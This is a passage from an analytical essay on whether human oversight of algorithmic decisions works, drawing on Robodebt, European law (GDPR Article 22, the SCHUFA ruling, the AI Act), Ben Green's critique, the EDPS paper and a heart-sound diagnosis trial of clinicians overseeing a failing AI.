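Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether a person gets help from the algorithm. The same people then work both with and without it, so any harm to their unassisted work makes the algorithm look better. In the Polish data, detection was 25.3 percent in examinations with AI and 22.4 percent in those without it during the same months, which suggests that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than it had been in the months before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason, though Zhou points out that this depends on whether the doctors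 in each trial had used AI before.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers rather than cases. Some always have the algorithm, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. They assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that one person's use doesn't affect another's decisions. Loan officers in the same branch talk to each other, so a bank would do better to randomise whole branches.

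Their skilling effect measures performance at the moment the help disappears, so it can't distinguish a lost skill from a lapse in attention. A good long-run study would keep testing officers for several weeks after the score is removed. Officers who recover within days had probably stopped paying attention, while those who need months of practice had lost some skill.

The tests should include routine files, files with a decisive fact that officers can find only by asking, and files where the score is wrong. The bank should test everyone before the study starts and keep workloads equal, since a change in workload is one of the main reasons to doubt the Polish result. The study would also need far more people than the colonoscopy studies had. If officers' test results typically vary by 10 points around the average, detecting a 5-point loss reliably takes about 63 officers in each group, or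 about 23 if their starting results predict their later ones well (a correlation of 0.8).

New officers need a separate comparison, because they may never acquire the skill that experienced officers could lose. The bank would have to train some of them without the score for several years and accept their extra mistakes. If it waits until every officer has trained with the score, it will have nobody to compare them with.

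## Whether requiring human oversight restores judgement

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an averaging formula to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom did not owe it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, did not use AI, but it replaced officers who made inquiries with a program that made none. Its failure seems to support laws that require a person to check automated decisions. Whether such laws would help depends on what that person can find out and whether anyone acts on the findings.

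### Robodebt

The agency compared the income that people on benefits had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person gave no satisfactory explanation, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on a benefit for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program averages to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She qualified for the full A$600 because she earned nothing while on the benefit. With an income of A$1,000, she would have qualified for only A$150.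 The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme adds a 10 percent penalty and bills her A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for someone with the same pay all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, explains in Austaxpolicy that it is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The law also required the agency to use what a person actually earned each fortnight.

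Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the royal commission into Robodebt. Before the scheme, a mismatch in the figures only prompted an inquiry. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring the employer to provide more detailed pay records. From September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 notices a week, and it left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Recipients now had to do the checking, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact.

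According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But having an officer approve each notice would not have been enough, because an officer who saw only the employer's total and the program's average would have found the arithmetic correct. The old system worked better because officers could ask for the missing pay records, much as the baker's loan officer asked about the street.

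People reviewed some of the debts, but this did not stop the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal set some aside because averaged income alone could not prove an overpayment. The agency corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, raised doubts about the scheme's legality but accepted the departments' assurances. Ministers then cited his 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

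In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging, after two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court. It later agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### What European law requires

European law has two main safeguards against decisions that nobody checks. The first is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that the person has explicitly consented to and decisions that are necessary for a contract. In those cases, the person can generally still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

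The word "solely" left a way around the rule. A credit bureau could say it only supplied a score, and a bank could say an employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score, and SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had weighted them. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

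Under the ruling, the test is how much the score influenced the decision, even if a person signed it. That influence is hard to measure, because officers who agree with nearly every score may be investigating every case or none. A court would need to know what the officers looked up and found.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

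These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, there will be no enforcement record to show whether they work.

Under Article 14, a bank could also warn its officers about automation bias and give them a button to override the score, yet not know how many wrong scores they catch.

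### Green's objection

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies government algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people cannot do. The policies then make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.

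The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this last problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor. American investigators criticised Uber for not doing enough to make sure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Although she was at fault for watching the show, Uber had given her a job that consisted mostly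 of watching a car drive itself, and Bainbridge had warned decades earlier that people cannot stay attentive in such jobs for long.

Allegheny County's hotline workers caught many of their system's faulty scores, so Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. But most of the bail judges who overruled a formula did worse than the formula. An agency that promises human oversight therefore can't assume that its own staff will catch errors as the hotline workers did.

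It is harder to test whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. The Australian government went ahead with Robodebt while openly reducing human checks, so the scheme's acceptance did not depend on a promise of human review. However, the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme protection similar to what such a promise might provide. Recipients also bore most of the consequences of the scheme's error, since they had to disprove the debts.

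### The Supervisor's conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published its paper in September 2025. It accepts much of Green's criticism but also describes what real oversight would require. Following work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets out four conditions:

- The system must give the operator a way to intervene and override it.
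- The operator must have the information needed to evaluate its decisions.
- The operator must be free to override it when appropriate.
- The operator must have "fitting intentions", meaning that they are actually trying to prevent harm.

A bank might meet the first condition by giving its loan officer an override button and still fail the other three. The officer may see only the score, expect trouble from her manager if a borrower she approved defaults, or care mostly about clearing her files on time.

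Poland's job centres had trouble with the third condition. From 2014 to 2019 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different kinds of help. Advisers could change the program's classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

The fourth condition can fail even when nobody intends harm. The Supervisor describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such people more authority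 would not necessarily make decisions fairer.

The Supervisor also uses Robodebt as an example of bad intentions, saying that staff were supposed to review the debts but passed them without proper checks because of performance targets. The royal commission puts more weight on the system's design, which was meant to remove staff wherever possible. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained internal documents, so its account is probably more reliable. The difference affects the remedy, because better targets would help where reviewers are rushing but not where there are no reviewers.

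### Explanations, training and accountability

Regulators and researchers have suggested many ways to improve human oversight. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, recommends dashboards that explain an AI system's output. But an explanation can make bad advice more convincing. The Supervisor cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, found that explanations reduced overreliance, mainly when the task was hard and the explanation was simple to follow.

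An explanation is most useful to someone who knows what is missing from it. If the baker's bank tells a loan officer that income fell and cash flow barely covers the debt, both statements are true, but neither gives the officer a reason to ask about roadworks. The baker will mention the roadworks if the bank gives her the same explanation. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the agency had calculated the debts. If the agency had written "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight", the woman in the example would have known what was wrong.

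Training seems to work better when trainees see the system fail. The Supervisor cites research on process control in which people who had seen an aid fail during training were less prone to automation bias. It advises showing operators real examples of wrong recommendations, though these can prepare them only for faults that somebody has already found.

Holding people accountable has had mixed results in experiments. It helped the students in the simulated plane, but did not make people check hiring advice significantly more carefully. The effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. A loan officer who expects blame only for exceptions that go wrong can avoid blame by making no exceptions. If she also has to explain a sample of the refusals she signed, she has some reason to look into them.

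### Lower caseloads and planted errors

Checking a case properly takes time, and organisations usually automate decisions to save it. If an officer had needed two hours to obtain and read the pay records behind each Robodebt notice, 20,000 notices a week would have required more than 1,100 full-time officers. The agency could have sent fewer notices, but the promised savings depended on sending many with little staff time.

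A much smaller team of about a dozen officers could have discovered that the method was wrong by checking 200 randomly chosen notices a week. If half the debts in the sample had been false, chance could not have explained it. The Supervisor warns that checking a sample comes too late for people whose cases have already gone wrong, and doesn't help those outside the sample unless the organisation acts on what it finds. Random sampling is therefore a good way to test a system, but a poor substitute for letting people contest their own cases.

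Airports already test screeners with software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells them at once whether they spotted the weapons. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes similar tests, using planted errors, for any organisation that claims to have human oversight. The organisation would measure how many of these errors its reviewers catch and set thresholds at which a decision must pass from the machine to a person.

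Planting errors to test reviewers is a good proposal, but an organisation can't learn much from only a handful. If a loan officer catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. The bank would do better to pool the results of several officers. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the system makes. Robodebt's designers might have planted some incorrect sums, and staff might have caught every one without questioning the income averaging.

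### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing requires people to reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's, in the hope that they will examine the evidence properly and treat the machine's answer as a second opinion. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues gives this some support, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first.

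Medicine is an important test because American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether such reviewers notice when an AI stops working.

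The researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound, while the other half classified it first and could then revise their answer.

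The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Cognitive forcing, which had people answer before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. In the last block, people who answered first got 52 percent right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 percent right. With only 24 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large benefit from cognitive forcing in that block very unlikely.

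Fatigue does not seem to explain the decline, because the first answers of people who first answered alone did not get significantly worse. In the later blocks, their first answers were better than their final ones, so they were giving up correct answers to agree with a failing system. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

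### Why the participants gave way

At least at first, the participants' deference was more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right about six times in seven, so she should usually defer to it. She goes wrong if she still believes the 96 percent figure after the AI has started to fail. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, which suggests that some of them took the growing disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse themselves.

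A hospital could notice the change without relying on the doctor's suspicion. With the same figures, she and a working AI should disagree in about 22 percent of cases. If the AI starts getting every case wrong, they will disagree in 80 percent. Cognitive forcing records the doctor's first answers, so a program could count these disagreements and raise an alarm, even if she then accepted the AI's answer each time. The trial did not test this, but detecting a failing AI would be a good reason to ask for a first answer even if doing so doesn't improve the final one.

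The trial also shows how oversight can do harm when the system works. In the first block, the AI was right in 90 percent of cases and people using it were right in 81 percent, so the hospital would have made fewer mistakes by using the AI without human review. In the last block, the AI was never right, while people were right 58 percent of the time. If a system always performed as it did in one of these two blocks, human review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about 13 percent of cases. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a hospital might reasonably accept more small errors in return for protection against a disaster.

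Real doctors may do better than the participants. They can examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test, and few machines go from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. But doctors are also busier, and a slower decline might be harder to notice. The participants could reject the advice, had the recording itself, were free to disagree and had no obvious reason to want a wrong diagnosis. They therefore seem to have met the Supervisor's four conditions, which may be necessary for good oversight but are evidently not enough.

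### Proving that oversight works first

Green proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The EDPS paper similarly calls for public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says that organisations should not use human review to compensate for systems that are unreliable or violate people's rights.

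Such a rule might well have stopped Robodebt. The agency launched the full online system without properly evaluating its pilots. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and officials told ministers that legislation would be needed. But Cabinet received a proposal stating that no legislation was needed. If the government had asked parliament to change the law, it would have had to defend averaging in public.

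But institutions can fail at oversight as badly as individuals do. The Ombudsman had powers that no front-line officer had, yet the departments persuaded him not to question the scheme's legality in his report. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore recommended giving departments a legal duty to assist his investigations. It also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and consider setting up a body to audit them. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government responded that it would consider a legal framework and such a body.

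Approval before deployment also takes time, during which people may go without a system that would have helped them, and the evidence for approval can go out of date. Schlicker and colleagues' AI was supposed to be 96 percent accurate, and a hospital that tested it while it was performing that well would have learned little about how its doctors would act when it failed. An adequate trial would have to compare the AI alone, doctors alone and the two together, both when the system works and when someone has deliberately broken it. The hospital would then have to repeat the trial as the system and its staff changed.

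The legal scholar Nicholson Price would rely less on doctors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his proposal that developers test medical AI with minimal clinician supervision before seeking approval, and that experts later check random samples of its work. This would suit places where no specialist is available to review that work. It also fits Green's demand for evidence, because developers could no longer rely on doctors to catch errors without evidence that they do.
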